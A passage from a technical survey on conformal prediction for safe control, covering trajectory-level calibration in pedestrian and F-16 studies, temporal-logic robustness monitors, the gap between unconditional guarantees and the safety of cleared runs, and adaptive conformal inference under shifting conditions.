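Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two methods on simulations of pedestrians and of an F-16 fighter jet manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. They set δ = 0.05 per episode and repeated each comparison over 100 random splits of the data.

| | Pedestrians | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Position, 20 steps over 2.5 seconds | Altitude, 25 steps over 2.5 seconds |
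| Calibration trajectories | 646, of which 50 for the weights | 1,000, of which 100, 200 or 400 for the weights |
| Trajectory coverage, single score | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Trajectory coverage, equal split | 0.995 | 0.993 |

The single score produced smaller regions in both studies, and the relative gain was larger for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails, meaning the rare large errors are much larger than the ordinary ones. As evidence, they show that the 1 − δ and 1 − δ/T quantiles are much further apart for the pedestrians than for the jet. With 646 trajectories, splitting δ across the steps uses the largest error recorded at each step.

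Tail length is a better explanation than overlapping misses, because the coverage figures imply that misses overlapped at least as much for the jet as for the pedestrians. If splitting used the full calibration sets, it missed an average of 20/647, or 0.031, steps per pedestrian trajectory. Only 0.55% of these trajectories had a miss, so those that did averaged five or six missed steps. The same calculation for the jet gives about seven.

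In the F-16 study, raising the number of trajectories used for the weights from 100 to 400 also made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer trajectories for C, and the standard deviation of coverage between trials rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points. Using 100 trajectories for the weights looks like the better choice for a practical system. These experiments tested only the regions, without using them in a planner.

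### Keeping a plan available while replanning

The closed-loop theorem of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) needs this assumption only at time zero, because it takes the maximum over more forecasts.

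For each of the 210 forecasts in a 20-step episode, Stamouli and colleagues divide the error by the largest error for the same forecast in the training data. The trajectory's score is the largest of these 210 ratios. One quantile of the scores from the calibration trajectories gives 210 prediction regions, which all contain the true values at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Their tests used δ = 0.1 and 610 calibration trajectories. Splitting δ equally among the 210 forecasts would have required at least 2,099 calibration trajectories.

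The joint guarantee lets the planner combine old and new forecasts. Suppose the forecasts from time zero and step 2 give different regions for a pedestrian's position at step 20. If both forecasts are correct, the pedestrian is in the intersection of the two regions, so a position is safe if it keeps the full margin from at least one of them. The planner accepts any such position. A new forecast can therefore add allowed positions but never remove them, so the rest of the previous plan always stays acceptable. By the theorem, if a plan exists at time zero, one exists at every later step, and the episode is free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem applies to episodes of fixed length, a robot that moves exactly as modelled, and pedestrians who do not react to the robot.

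The plan at time zero has to cover the whole episode and avoid the large regions for late steps, so there may be no such plan. The operator finds this out before the robot moves. But the guarantee averages over all crossings, including those the robot never starts. If the robot finds an initial plan in only half of them, the guarantee allows violations in up to a fraction 2δ of the crossings it starts.

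In one simulated crossing, the older controller of Lindemann and colleagues classified the target position as safe at time zero but unsafe at step 2, and was then left without a plan. The new controller had a plan throughout. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 within the older ones, and Stamouli and colleagues conclude that the new regions are tighter. But 973 is surprisingly high, since a single quantile of 610 scores should cover about 900 of 1,000 trajectories, with a standard deviation of about 15. Either the count involved fewer than 210 regions per trajectory, or the test crossings were easier than the calibration crossings. Either way, the two counts are weak evidence about region size.

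### Predicting the system's own behaviour

The score can be any number computed from a whole trajectory, including how well the trajectory satisfies a temporal-logic requirement. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, use such a score to predict how the system itself will behave under a fixed policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions). The user picks a quantity to track at each step, such as the accumulated cost of controlling an invasive plant over 50 steps, which is one of the paper's examples. For the robot in the hall, it could be the distance to the nearest person.

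The basic method estimates the mean and standard deviation of the quantity at each step from one set of runs. The score of a further run is its largest deviation from the mean at any step, measured in standard deviations. This is the maximum score again, with weights set by the spread at each step. A second version first trains a regression model to predict an interval for each step from the starting state, then applies a conformal correction so that the intervals hold at all steps together. An interval for the robot's distance from people would need no extra margin for forecast errors. The runs would already include people's reactions to the robot, but a change of policy would require new runs.

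These intervals depend on the starting state, but their guarantee is an average over starting states, so it can hold even if the intervals always fail from one rare starting state. Dietterich and Hostetler propose a heuristic check for whether failures cluster in this way. They also found that coverage varied considerably with the set of runs. For safety-critical uses, they replace the calibrated quantile with an upper confidence bound on it, so that most sets of runs give the stated coverage.

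*TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari et al., 2026) builds similar protection into forecasts of radio channels. Its radii depend on the forecast step and on how difficult the trajectory looks. Calibration selects a rule that, with high confidence over the calibration data, leaves at most 10% of future trajectories with a miss. In the tests, 93.3% of trajectories had no misses. Part of the excess over 90% comes from requiring that confidence.

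### Coverage from a particular starting state

The averaging over starting states causes a problem in a theorem by Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. Their method trains a control policy together with a neural network that predicts how the system moves. From a given starting state, the network predicts the state at each step up to a chosen horizon, and conformal regions around the predictions show where the system could be. The starting state passes if none of these regions touches an unsafe state. With δ as the per-episode failure allowance of the regions and β as the allowance for an unrepresentative sample of starting states, the theorem states

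P(safe at every step) ≥ (share that pass − sampling error) × (1 − δ) × (1 − β).

The theorem assumes that the conformal guarantee holds "for every fixed initial state". Split conformal prediction does not provide this, with or without the maximum score. The misses could occur mostly in starting states that pass, in which case multiplying by 1 − δ would overstate safety.

An episode is safe if its starting state passes and its regions hold. If a share x of starting states pass and at most a share δ of episodes contain a miss, at least x − δ of episodes are safe. This corrected bound is lower than the theorem's x(1 − δ) by δ(1 − x). Ma and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and test 2,000 starting states. If all 2,000 pass, sampling error reduces x to about 0.97, and the correction lowers the bound by only 0.3 percentage points. If half of them passed, it would lower the bound by 5 points. Even with 2,000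 passes, the theorem's bound is only about 83%, so the false assumption matters less here than the choice of allowances.

Ma and colleagues calibrated with both the single score and the union bound, and the two gave nearly the same verified safety in most of their seven control tasks. The union bound did better in one, a drone moving in two dimensions. They say the results were close because errors were similar at all steps, which made the best weights nearly equal, and equal weights correspond to the union bound. But equal weights don't make the two methods equivalent, because the single score still uses a 90% quantile while the union bound uses a much higher one. A likelier reason is that a starting state passes whenever its regions stay clear of unsafe states, so if the policy keeps a good distance from them, the state passes even with the union bound's larger regions.

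### When only one long series exists

All of these methods need many separate episodes. An operator with one long recording has only one trajectory, so n = 1. If the recording has natural breaks, such as a new group of pedestrians every few minutes, cutting it there may produce episodes that are close to exchangeable. Otherwise, the operator has to make an assumption about how quickly the process's dependence on its past decays.

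Lee and Matni's *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* calibrates on the individual steps of one recording and bounds the extra error caused by dependence between them. Its most useful result is for mixing processes, which settle into a stable pattern and whose distant steps are almost independent. The proof sorts the steps into groups whose members are far apart, and the extra error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the group size. If steps must be 100 apart to be nearly independent, a recording of 40,000 steps gives about the precision of 400 independent examples. The guarantee covers one future point, so a 20-step episode would again require splitting the error allowance among its steps.

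He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, cover a whole future stretch of H steps. They slide a window along the series and compute one score per position. For each forecast distance, they divide the squared error by its recent average, and the score is the mean of these ratios over the H steps. If the series is mixing and its statistical behaviour does not change over time, the coverage of the whole stretch differs from the target by at most a constant times

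n^(−ζ/(2ζ+d)) + √(D/n).

Here n is the number of usable windows, and D, which grows with H, measures how many time steps each score spans. The first term comes from adapting the region to d measured conditions, and ζ describes how smoothly the errors vary with those conditions. Under this bound, long horizons and heavily overlapping windows need longer recordings. The bound's constant is unknown in practice, so an operator cannot use it to certify 95% coverage for a particular robot. A hall whose crowd changes between morning and noon would also violate the assumption that behaviour stays the same over time.

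Taking the mean also makes this score awkward for collision avoidance, because the score can be low despite a large error at one step if the other errors are small. A planner that needs a margin for each step must therefore allow for nearly all of the total error falling on that step. With ten independent, normally distributed errors and 90% joint coverage, the margin is 4.0 standard deviations per step, compared with 2.6 for the maximum score.

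### Chains of language-model decisions

The same distinction between one step and a whole run arises when a language model makes several decisions in a row. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies agents that make two decisions about each piece of network traffic they inspect. The first assigns the traffic to one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, and the second identifies which of four variants of an attack it is. For each decision, the agent outputs a conformal set of possible labels. Li defines the trajectory miscoverage rate as the probability that at least one set leaves out the true label.

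Li tested six open models on two datasets, with a 10% error allowance for each trajectory, split equally between the stages. On average, both sets contained the true label for 92.7% of inputs. The lowest rate among the 12 model-dataset combinations was 89.4%, which is within the normal variation between calibration sets.

A single maximum score would also suit this problem, and Li recommends it when one team can calibrate all stages on the same examples. Stages from different vendors may provide only pass/fail records, so Li also audits the finished pipeline by running it on labelled traffic, counting the inputs with a miss at either stage, and computing an upper confidence limit for the share of such inputs. Like the limit for the simulated car in CARLA, this one works for any system and describes the particular pipeline in use. With 397 audit inputs for one dataset and 109 for the other,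 the limit averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% from splitting. With 3,500 and 1,376, the average fell to 8.6%, and the limit was below 10% in seven of the 12 combinations.

Misses at the two stages overlapped strongly on one dataset (correlation 0.58) and hardly at all on the other (0.01). On the first dataset, the overlap stayed about the same when different models handled the two stages, so it seems to come from inputs that are hard for every model.

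An operator cannot monitor the miscoverage rate during use, because detecting a miss requires the true label. The operator can see the sets, though, and might send an input to a human analyst whenever its set does not contain exactly one label. Li does not compute this escalation rate and warns that it generally differs from the miscoverage rate. The two rates were probably close in these tests, because fewer than 0.1% of sets had more than one label and nearly all misses were empty sets. An analyst can deal with an empty set before it does harm, but a set containing a single wrong label would not be escalated, and less accurate models would produce more of these.

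Li also ran the first-stage classifiers on traffic from the dataset they had not been calibrated on. The miss rate was 100% in all 12 combinations, even for a model whose top choice was right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed quickly. But in the combination with the fewest empty sets, about 4% of inputs received a set that contained only wrong labels and looked like normal output.

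## Calibrating temporal-logic robustness

A safety requirement can provide the score for a trajectory if it assigns each trajectory a number. Requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, assign a number called robustness. Robustness is positive when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin by which it does so.

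### From a requirement to a number

An STL requirement is built from conditions on the state at a single instant. Each condition has a function that is at least zero when the condition holds. For "the altitude is at least 750 metres", the function is the altitude minus 750. Larger requirements combine these conditions, and each way of combining them has its own rule for computing robustness.

| Requirement | Robustness |
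|---|---|
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A, during some interval | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| Eventually A, during some interval | The largest value of A in the interval |
| Not A | Minus the value of A |

If an aircraft's altitude over four steps is 900, 820, 770 and 810 metres, its robustness for "always above 750 metres" is 20, the smallest margin at any step. Its robustness for "eventually above 850 metres" is 50, the largest margin at any step.

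The rules also apply to nested requirements. Suppose a robot must always stay half a metre from people and eventually come within a metre of the exit. If it comes no closer than 0.7 metres to anyone and gets within 0.4 metres of the exit, the two parts have robustness 0.2 and 0.6, and the whole requirement has robustness 0.2, the smaller of the two.

The size of a robustness value is harder to interpret when a requirement mixes units. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives the example of an aircraft that must stay above 100 feet and must fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. Computing the robustness of this requirement means comparing feet with feet per second. The sign still indicates whether the requirement is met, but a robustness of 20 could be a large margin in one unit and a small one in the other.

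### The direct method

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use robustness to monitor a system during an episode. The monitor records the states up to a chosen step t, and a neural network forecasts the rest. The recorded and forecast states together form a predicted trajectory with robustness ρ̂. The true robustness ρ becomes known only later.

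The direct method calibrates the difference between them. For each calibration run, the monitor makes its forecast at the same step t and computes the score

R = ρ̂ − ρ,

which is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. The threshold C is again the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of the n scores. In a new run, ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowance for one check in one episode. The monitor clears the run if ρ̂ is greater than C.

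Suppose the lowest altitude in the forecast is 800 metres, so the predicted margin is 50, and C is 30. The lower bound on the true margin is then 20, which means the aircraft stays at or above 770 metres. With a predicted margin of 25, the bound would be −5 and the monitor would not clear the run, even though the forecast stays above the limit and so does not predict a violation.

Forecast errors now count only if they change the margin. An error of 200 metres while the aircraft is at 3,000 metres leaves the minimum unchanged. A forecast that gets the depth of a dive right but its timing wrong scores zero, and one that is too pessimistic scores below zero. All three would count as errors under the maximum-error score.

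A new requirement generally requires new scores, but the forecaster can stay the same. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes monitors that need new labels and more training for each new requirement. Each monitor is a neural network that predicts from the current state whether the system will satisfy one particular requirement, or with what robustness. Its training labels come from a verification tool or simulator, and once trained, it is much faster than the tool.

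### The indirect method

The indirect method builds a region around the forecast for every future state. Lindemann and colleagues split δ equally among the forecast steps, so the regions all contain the true states with probability at least 1 − δ. For each condition and step, the monitor finds the condition's lowest robustness anywhere in that step's region, then combines these values with the usual minimum and maximum rules. The result is a lower bound on the true robustness whenever the regions all contain the true states.

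This works because minima and maxima never fall when their inputs rise. The value of a negation does fall when its input rises, so a lower bound on A gives no lower bound on "not A". The method therefore first rewrites the requirement without negations, which is always possible.

In the example with a predicted margin of 50, suppose the lowest forecast, 800 metres, is for step 150, where the region has a radius of 35 metres. The worst-case margin there is 15. At step 200 the forecast is 820 metres but the radius is 90, so the worst-case margin is −20. The indirect method's lower bound is therefore −20, and it doesn't clear the run, although the direct method does.

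The indirect method identifies step 200 as the problem, whereas the direct method returns only a single number. In a requirement with several conditions, the worst values also show which condition might fail. A controller could use this to change its plan, for example by climbing earlier. However, a negative worst value indicates only a possible cause, and here it comes from the wide region at step 200, not a low forecast.

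The indirect method provides an explanation, but it needs more calibration data and is more conservative than the direct method. With δ = 0.05, the direct method needs at least 19 calibration runs for any horizon, while the indirect method needs 3,999 for 200 steps if δ is split equally across them.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for most of the extra calibration data by replacing the split with one maximum score per run. The score is either the largest scaled error in the forecast states or the largest scaled overestimate of any single condition, such as "altitude minus 750", at any step. Both versions still give a separate bound for each condition and step, and they need no more calibration data than the direct method, apart from the runs that set the scales.

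Some of the caution remains, because the lower bound assumes the worst value occurs everywhere at once. In the survey's F-16 example, the monitor checks the aircraft at step 80 of 150, using 700 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The indirect method with a maximum score covered the true robustness much more than 95% of the time, and its bounds were visibly looser than the direct method's. The equal split therefore only partly explains the indirect method's caution. The direct method's bound held in 93.4% of 500 repetitions, which is within normal variation if each repetition contributed one test run.

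Calibrating conditions instead of states helps somewhat. In another F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues found that it brought coverage closer to the target. It is also faster during a run, because it only subtracts a stored number from each condition's predicted value. The state-level version has to search each region for the worst value, which is slow when the condition has an awkward shape. The direct method evaluates the formula once and subtracts C.

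### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The aircraft had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). They trained the forecaster on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100. They made every check at step 230, with δ = 0.05.

The direct method's lower bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs. No run that either method cleared violated the requirement. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates, largely because of the calibration formula. The indirect method split δ over 200 steps and so used the largest error at every step, whereas the direct method used the 284th largest of its 5,680 scores.

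The second test used two neural-network controllers that steer a car around a long left turn in CARLA. One had learned by imitating a driver, and the other used a barrier function (a function that keeps the car inside a safe set), also learned from expert driving. For each controller, the researchers had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. They used only the direct method, because with 200 calibration runs the equal split would give finite regions for at most 10 forecast steps.

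The car had to meet two requirements. The lane limit required it to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. Under the recovery rule, whenever its distance from the centre reached 1.25, the car had five seconds to begin a five-second stretch at 1.25 or less.

| Requirement | Controller | Bound held, of 100 runs | Cleared but violated, of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane limit | Imitation | 95 | 1 |
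| Lane limit | Barrier function | 95 | 0 |
| Recovery rule | Imitation | 98 | 1 |
| Recovery rule | Barrier function | 92 | 2 |

The observed coverage of 92% is consistent with the theorem. With 200 calibration runs, the true coverage varies by about 1.5 percentage points, and testing on 100 runs adds about 2.2 points of noise.

The paper presents the last column the other way round, as the number of runs in which "cleared" implied "safe". That number includes every run the monitor never cleared. The results therefore agree with the theorem, but they don't give the share of cleared runs that were safe, which is what someone relying on the monitor would want to know.

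### Cleared but unsafe

The theorem for the direct method does not provide that share, although it appears to. Under the theorem, if ρ̂ > C, the system satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. But according to a footnote, the paper's probabilities are unconditional, so they cannot depend on the forecast for the current run. If 20% of all flights break the altitude limit, the unconditional probability of satisfying it is 80%, whatever the monitor forecasts for a particular flight.

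The proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose a run is unsafe, so ρ ≤ 0, and the monitor clears it, so ρ̂ > C. Then R = ρ̂ − ρ is greater than C, which happens with probability at most δ. Hence

P(cleared and unsafe) ≤ δ,

and dividing by the probability of clearing a run gives

P(unsafe, given cleared) ≤ δ / P(cleared).

With δ = 0.05, if the monitor clears 90% of runs, at most 5.6% of the cleared runs may be unsafe. If it clears only 10%, up to half of the cleared runs may be unsafe. Out of 1,000 runs, it would clear 100, and 50 of those could violate the requirement without breaking the guarantee.

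A cleared run is most likely to be unsafe when the system is often close to the limit or beyond it. The monitor clears runs with a high predicted margin, and some predictions are high because they are wrong. If every run breaks the limit, the monitor can still clear up to 5% of them, all wrongly. The indirect method has the same problem, since it also clears runs using a bound that may fail in 5% of all runs.

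Later work by the same group correctly states the theorem as a lower bound on robustness, P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ. But the survey and Zhao et al. both add that a positive bound guarantees satisfaction with probability 1 − δ, which is easy to misread in the same way.

Lindemann and colleagues also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which a run would pass. That number is useful for ranking runs, and it behaves like a p-value in that at most 2% of all runs are both unsafe and have a smallest δ of 2% or less. It is not the run's own probability of violation, so a run with a value of 2% could still have a much higher chance than that of ending in a violation.

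Published test results show how far these rates can differ. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that sees only images and must use them to infer quantities such as distance. It judges whether a requirement has held over the last few steps, so its errors come from perception, not forecasting. They tested it on recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with a 10% error allowance for a randomly chosen moment in an episode. The table shows the results for two safety requirements, which the paper labels p_s and p_τ. The third row follows from the others.

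| | p_s | p_τ |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that were safe | 96% | 62% |
| Moments the monitor cleared | 85.0% | 32.6% |
| Moments both cleared and unsafe | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe share of cleared moments | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Cleared share of unsafe moments | 31.9% | 7.4% |

The conformal guarantee limits only the third row, to 10%, and both requirements are well below that limit. For p_τ, the guarantee alone would have allowed up to 31% of cleared moments to be unsafe, so the monitor did much better than the guarantee required. For p_s, cleared moments were almost always safe, but mainly because unsafe moments were rare. The monitor cleared almost a third of the unsafe moments that did occur.

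### Guarantees for dangerous runs and for cleared runs

One remedy is to control the last row of that table. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) presents a warning system that fails to alert in fewer than a chosen fraction ε of dangerous situations. The calibration formula can provide this kind of guarantee if all the calibration examples are dangerous. Cairoli and colleagues describe a related technique, label-conditional conformal prediction, which calibrates safe and unsafe examples separately. Ordinary calibration limits the error rate over both groups together, so its guarantee can hold even when the monitor is wrong about most of the unsafe examples.

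Luo points out that data on unsafe situations can be very expensive. With ε = 5%, the formula requires at least 19 dangerous runs. If 2% of runs are dangerous, the operator has to record about 950 runs to get that many. A simulator may be the only acceptable place to record them.

This guarantee still doesn't directly say how often a cleared run is unsafe, which depends on two other rates:

P(unsafe, given cleared) = P(cleared, given unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(cleared).

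If 2% of runs are unsafe and 10% are cleared, then with ε = 5% at most 1% of cleared runs are unsafe. The ordinary guarantee with δ = 5% allows up to 50% of cleared runs to be unsafe. If 40% of runs were unsafe and 10% were still cleared, the limit with ε = 5% would rise to 20%.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) sets the monitor the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of safety given the observations so far. A pilot or operator would want this probability, but conformal calibration of robustness doesn't estimate it, because it averages over all runs, including those with very different observations. The paper also measures errors asymmetrically, because a false alarm is safe and a missed alarm is not.

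An operator can also measure the unsafe share of cleared runs directly. After fixing C, the operator records new runs, keeps only those that the monitor clears and counts the violations. If there are none in 59 cleared runs, a standard 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe share is just under 5%. At a clearing rate of 10%, this takes about 590 new runs. The result applies only to that monitor and threshold, but it bounds the quantity of interest without requiring any dangerous runs.

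### Checking more than once

The theorem also fixes the monitoring step t in advance. The F-16 monitor checked at step 230, using a threshold from calibration runs also stopped at step 230. A real monitor would probably check repeatedly, perhaps at every step, and each check has its own chance of failure.

How the failures add up depends on the requirement. If it always concerns the next 200 steps, each check covers a different 200-step window, so failures can accumulate from check to check, as they do from step to step with per-step regions.

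If the requirement concerns the whole episode, only unsafe runs can be wrongly cleared, so the share of unsafe runs is another upper limit on the share of runs wrongly cleared at least once. This limit may not help much. Suppose 30% of runs are unsafe and each check wrongly clears 5% of all runs. If the checks err on different runs, six checks are enough to clear every unsafe run. An operator who keeps checking and acts on the first clearance, for example by handing control to an autopilot, gives each unsafe run many chances to be wrongly cleared.

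Pooling overlapping windows from the calibration runs does not solve this because, as Cairoli and colleagues note, such windows are not exchangeable. The methods for covering all steps of a trajectory do work. The operator can divide δ among the checks, or can use the largest scaled overestimate at any check as the score for the run:

R = max over checks t of (ρ̂_t − ρ_t) / s_t.

Here ρ̂_t is the robustness predicted at check t, ρ_t is the true value for the requirement at that check, and s_t is a scale fixed in advance, larger for early checks, where forecasts are less reliable. The lower bounds for an episode then all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of any wrong clearance in that episode is at most δ.

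Hoxha and colleagues calibrate a maximum of this kind and compare it with calibration at one random moment per episode. Random-moment calibration guarantees that the expected share of moments at which the bound fails is at most 10%. Calibrating the maximum guarantees that, in at least 90% of episodes, the bound never fails.

The monitor cleared fewer moments under the stronger guarantee. In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, one requirement was that a robot had enough room in front of it during the last four steps, which was true at practically every moment. The monitor cleared 96.7% of moments with random-moment calibration but only 49.8% with episode calibration, because the amount it subtracted from each prediction rose from 0.39 to 5.82. In the Waymo data, clearances for the corresponding requirement fell from 96.9% to 64.1%. For a combination of three safety requirements, which held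 at 34% of moments, they fell from 2.6% to zero.

In return, the monitor with episode calibration made no wrong clearances in the tests of any requirement, well below the 10% allowance. This suggests that the largest error in an episode often occurs when the system is far from danger, though the score still counts it in full. A monitor that clears half of all safe moments may be acceptable if the system slows down at uncleared moments, but not if it makes an emergency stop.

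Hoxha and colleagues also compared two designs that resemble the direct and indirect methods. The first predicts the robustness of each "always" or "eventually" condition directly. The second predicts only current values, such as the present distance, and combines them over time. With random-moment calibration in the crossing, the first design subtracted 0.56 for a window of 16 steps, while the second subtracted 2.25. For a window of one step, the first subtracted 0.33 and the second 0.21. Calibrating the requirement directly is therefore not always tighter, because predicting current values is an easier learning task.

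Two papers from October 2026 handle repeated checks differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* monitors a certificate, a function of the system's state whose expected behaviour supports a proof of safety. The monitor raises an alarm when the data indicate that the deployed system breaks the certificate's conditions. If the conditions hold, the probability of an alarm at any sampling time is at most δ. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* proves a similar limit over a whole horizon. In tests with valid certificates, the highest alarm rates from any starting state were 11.4% and 3.5% for its two monitors, both below the permitted level.

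These results solve the repetition problem for false alarms but not for wrong clearances. An operator could check at every step without steadily accumulating false alarms, but the absence of an alarm would not show that the current run is safe.

### Requirements need a deadline

All of these STL methods assume a bounded requirement, meaning that every "always" and "eventually" applies to a finite interval. Calibration requires the true robustness, which can then be computed from a finite recording. The recording's required length is the sum of the nested intervals. The car's recovery rule allows five seconds to begin recovering and then requires five seconds near the centre, so the recording has to continue for ten seconds after the last drift that the rule covers.

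This restriction excludes "the robot never hits anyone" and "the robot eventually reaches the exit" when they have no time limit. A finite recording can refute the first by showing a collision or confirm the second by showing the robot reach the exit, but otherwise it leaves them undecided. The restriction also excludes stability (settling near a target as time goes on indefinitely) and forward invariance (never leaving a safe set once inside it), which no finite recording can confirm.

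Lindemann and colleagues assume bounded formulas but write both CARLA requirements with an interval from ten seconds to infinity. The experiment can only have tested these requirements up to the end of the recordings. If a drift occurs in the last ten seconds, the recording may end before its outcome under the recovery rule can be fully scored.

The restriction barely matters for a robot that crosses a hall in 20 steps, because "always" can mean "until step 20". A longer deadline requires calibration runs of the same length and forecasts that reach further ahead, which usually makes C larger.

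## How adaptive conformal inference controls the long-run miss rate

The guarantees for split conformal regions, single trajectory scores and STL monitors all assume exchangeable episodes, but episodes in a hall with a changing crowd may never be exchangeable. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops this assumption and instead adjusts the regions in response to past misses.

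### The update

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps a list of past scores, as split conformal prediction does, but changes the level at which it reads the radius off the list. At step t the radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the scores. With α_t = 0.05, about 95% of past errors fit inside the disc, and with α_t = 0.5 only half do. Once the pedestrian's true position is known, err_t is 1 if the step was a miss and 0 otherwise, and the level for the next step is

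α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With a target α = 0.05 and a step size γ = 0.05, a covered step raises the level by 0.0025 and a miss lowers it by 0.0475, so one miss cancels the increases from 19 covered steps.

α_t can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the guarantee depends on how the region is defined in these cases. The region is infinite when α_t is below 0, so a miss is impossible, and empty when α_t is above 1, so a miss is certain.

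### Why the miss rate converges

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It moves by less than γ per step, so a step that takes it below 0 still leaves it above −γ. The next step is then covered, which raises the level. The same reasoning gives the upper bound.

Now add up the updates for steps 1 to T. The intermediate levels cancel. If M is the number of misses, what remains is

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − M), or M = Tα + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

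Putting in the two extreme values of α_{T+1} gives

Tα − (1 − α_1 + γ)/γ ≤ M ≤ Tα + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

The number of misses M after T steps stays within fixed margins above and below αT, so the miss rate M/T converges to α as T grows. The derivation uses no probabilities, so the result holds with a bad forecaster, a crowd that changes without warning, or even an adversary who sees each region before deciding where the pedestrian will stand.

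Gibbs and Candès state the result using the larger of the two margins on both sides. Stating the margins separately is more useful to an operator because the upper one is usually much smaller. The table gives both limits for α = α_1 = 0.05.

| Steps | Misses at exactly 5% | Limits with γ = 0.05 | Limits with γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one crossing) | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 16 |
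| 1,000 | 50 | 30 to 52 | 0 to 61 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 480 to 502 | 309 to 511 |

The limits for γ = 0.05 are nearly exact. The level can't quite reach −γ or 1 + γ, so the true maximum is 6 misses in 100 steps, and the true range is 31 to 51 misses in 1,000 steps.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments because a larger γ makes the regions swing between too large and too small. But the table shows that with the smaller step size, more than half the steps of a single crossing could be misses.

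If the operator starts the level at −γ(1 − α), here −0.0475, the upper limit no longer includes the extra misses and M never exceeds Tα. However, the first 19 regions are then infinite. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) uses a similarly low starting level in a method whose limits hold at all times simultaneously.

ACI also requires knowing whether a step was a miss before setting the next region. A forecast five steps ahead can't be checked until five steps later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) analyses this case as several interleaved sequences, each with its own level and bound. The margins in these bounds add up, so with a delay of five steps and γ = 0.05, the limit on misses in 100 steps rises from 7 to 15.

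In practice, ACI tracks its target well. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 10% target miss rate and averaged coverage over windows of about two years. ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. When the level was held fixed instead, coverage dropped far below 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a two-year average can't show whether the misses were spread out or clustered.

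### Misses that have to happen

The lower limit is unusual for a safety method because it guarantees failures. If ACI starts at 0.05 and the first 381 steps are all covered, α_t rises above 1 and the region at step 382 is empty. An empty region can't contain the truth, so that step is a miss even if the forecast is perfect. An operator who runs ACI through 20 crossings of 20 steps each will therefore have a miss in at least one crossing.

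For any positive α, every long enough run contains at least one miss. A miss is not necessarily a safety violation, but the operator cannot argue that such a run is safe by claiming it has no misses.

Resetting the level to 0.05 before every crossing would keep it away from 1, but the long-run guarantee would no longer hold. Each crossing could begin with two misses followed by 18 infinite regions, which would keep the miss rate at 10% for as long as the robot operated.

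### Misses in a row

Suppose the hall is almost still for 19 crossings, or 380 steps, and every forecast error is smaller than any on ACI's list. All 380 steps are covered, so the level climbs from 0.05 to 1 and the discs become as small as they can get. Then a school party arrives. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0475, and the level falls below 0 only after the 22nd miss. This makes 22 misses in a row possible, so the twentieth crossing can have a miss at all 20 steps.

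Over those 20 crossings, the miss rate is exactly 5%. The result is also good if the operator counts crossings with a miss, since there is only one. But during that crossing, every region was invalid as the robot moved through its most crowded hall.

This example requires a fixed list of scores. If ACI replaces old scores with recent ones, the small errors soon fill the list and the level stays closer to its target. Starting from a level of 0.05, ACI can miss at most twice in a row with γ = 0.05 and at most 11 times in a row with γ = 0.005.

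*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) proposes reporting the average length of a streak of misses alongside coverage, because two methods that both cover 12 of 15 steps can have streaks of very different lengths. If misses were independent and occurred at 5% of steps, the average streak would last 1/0.95, or about 1.05, steps. An average of exactly 1 means that a miss never follows another miss, which suggests that the method overreacts to each one.

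### Everything or nothing

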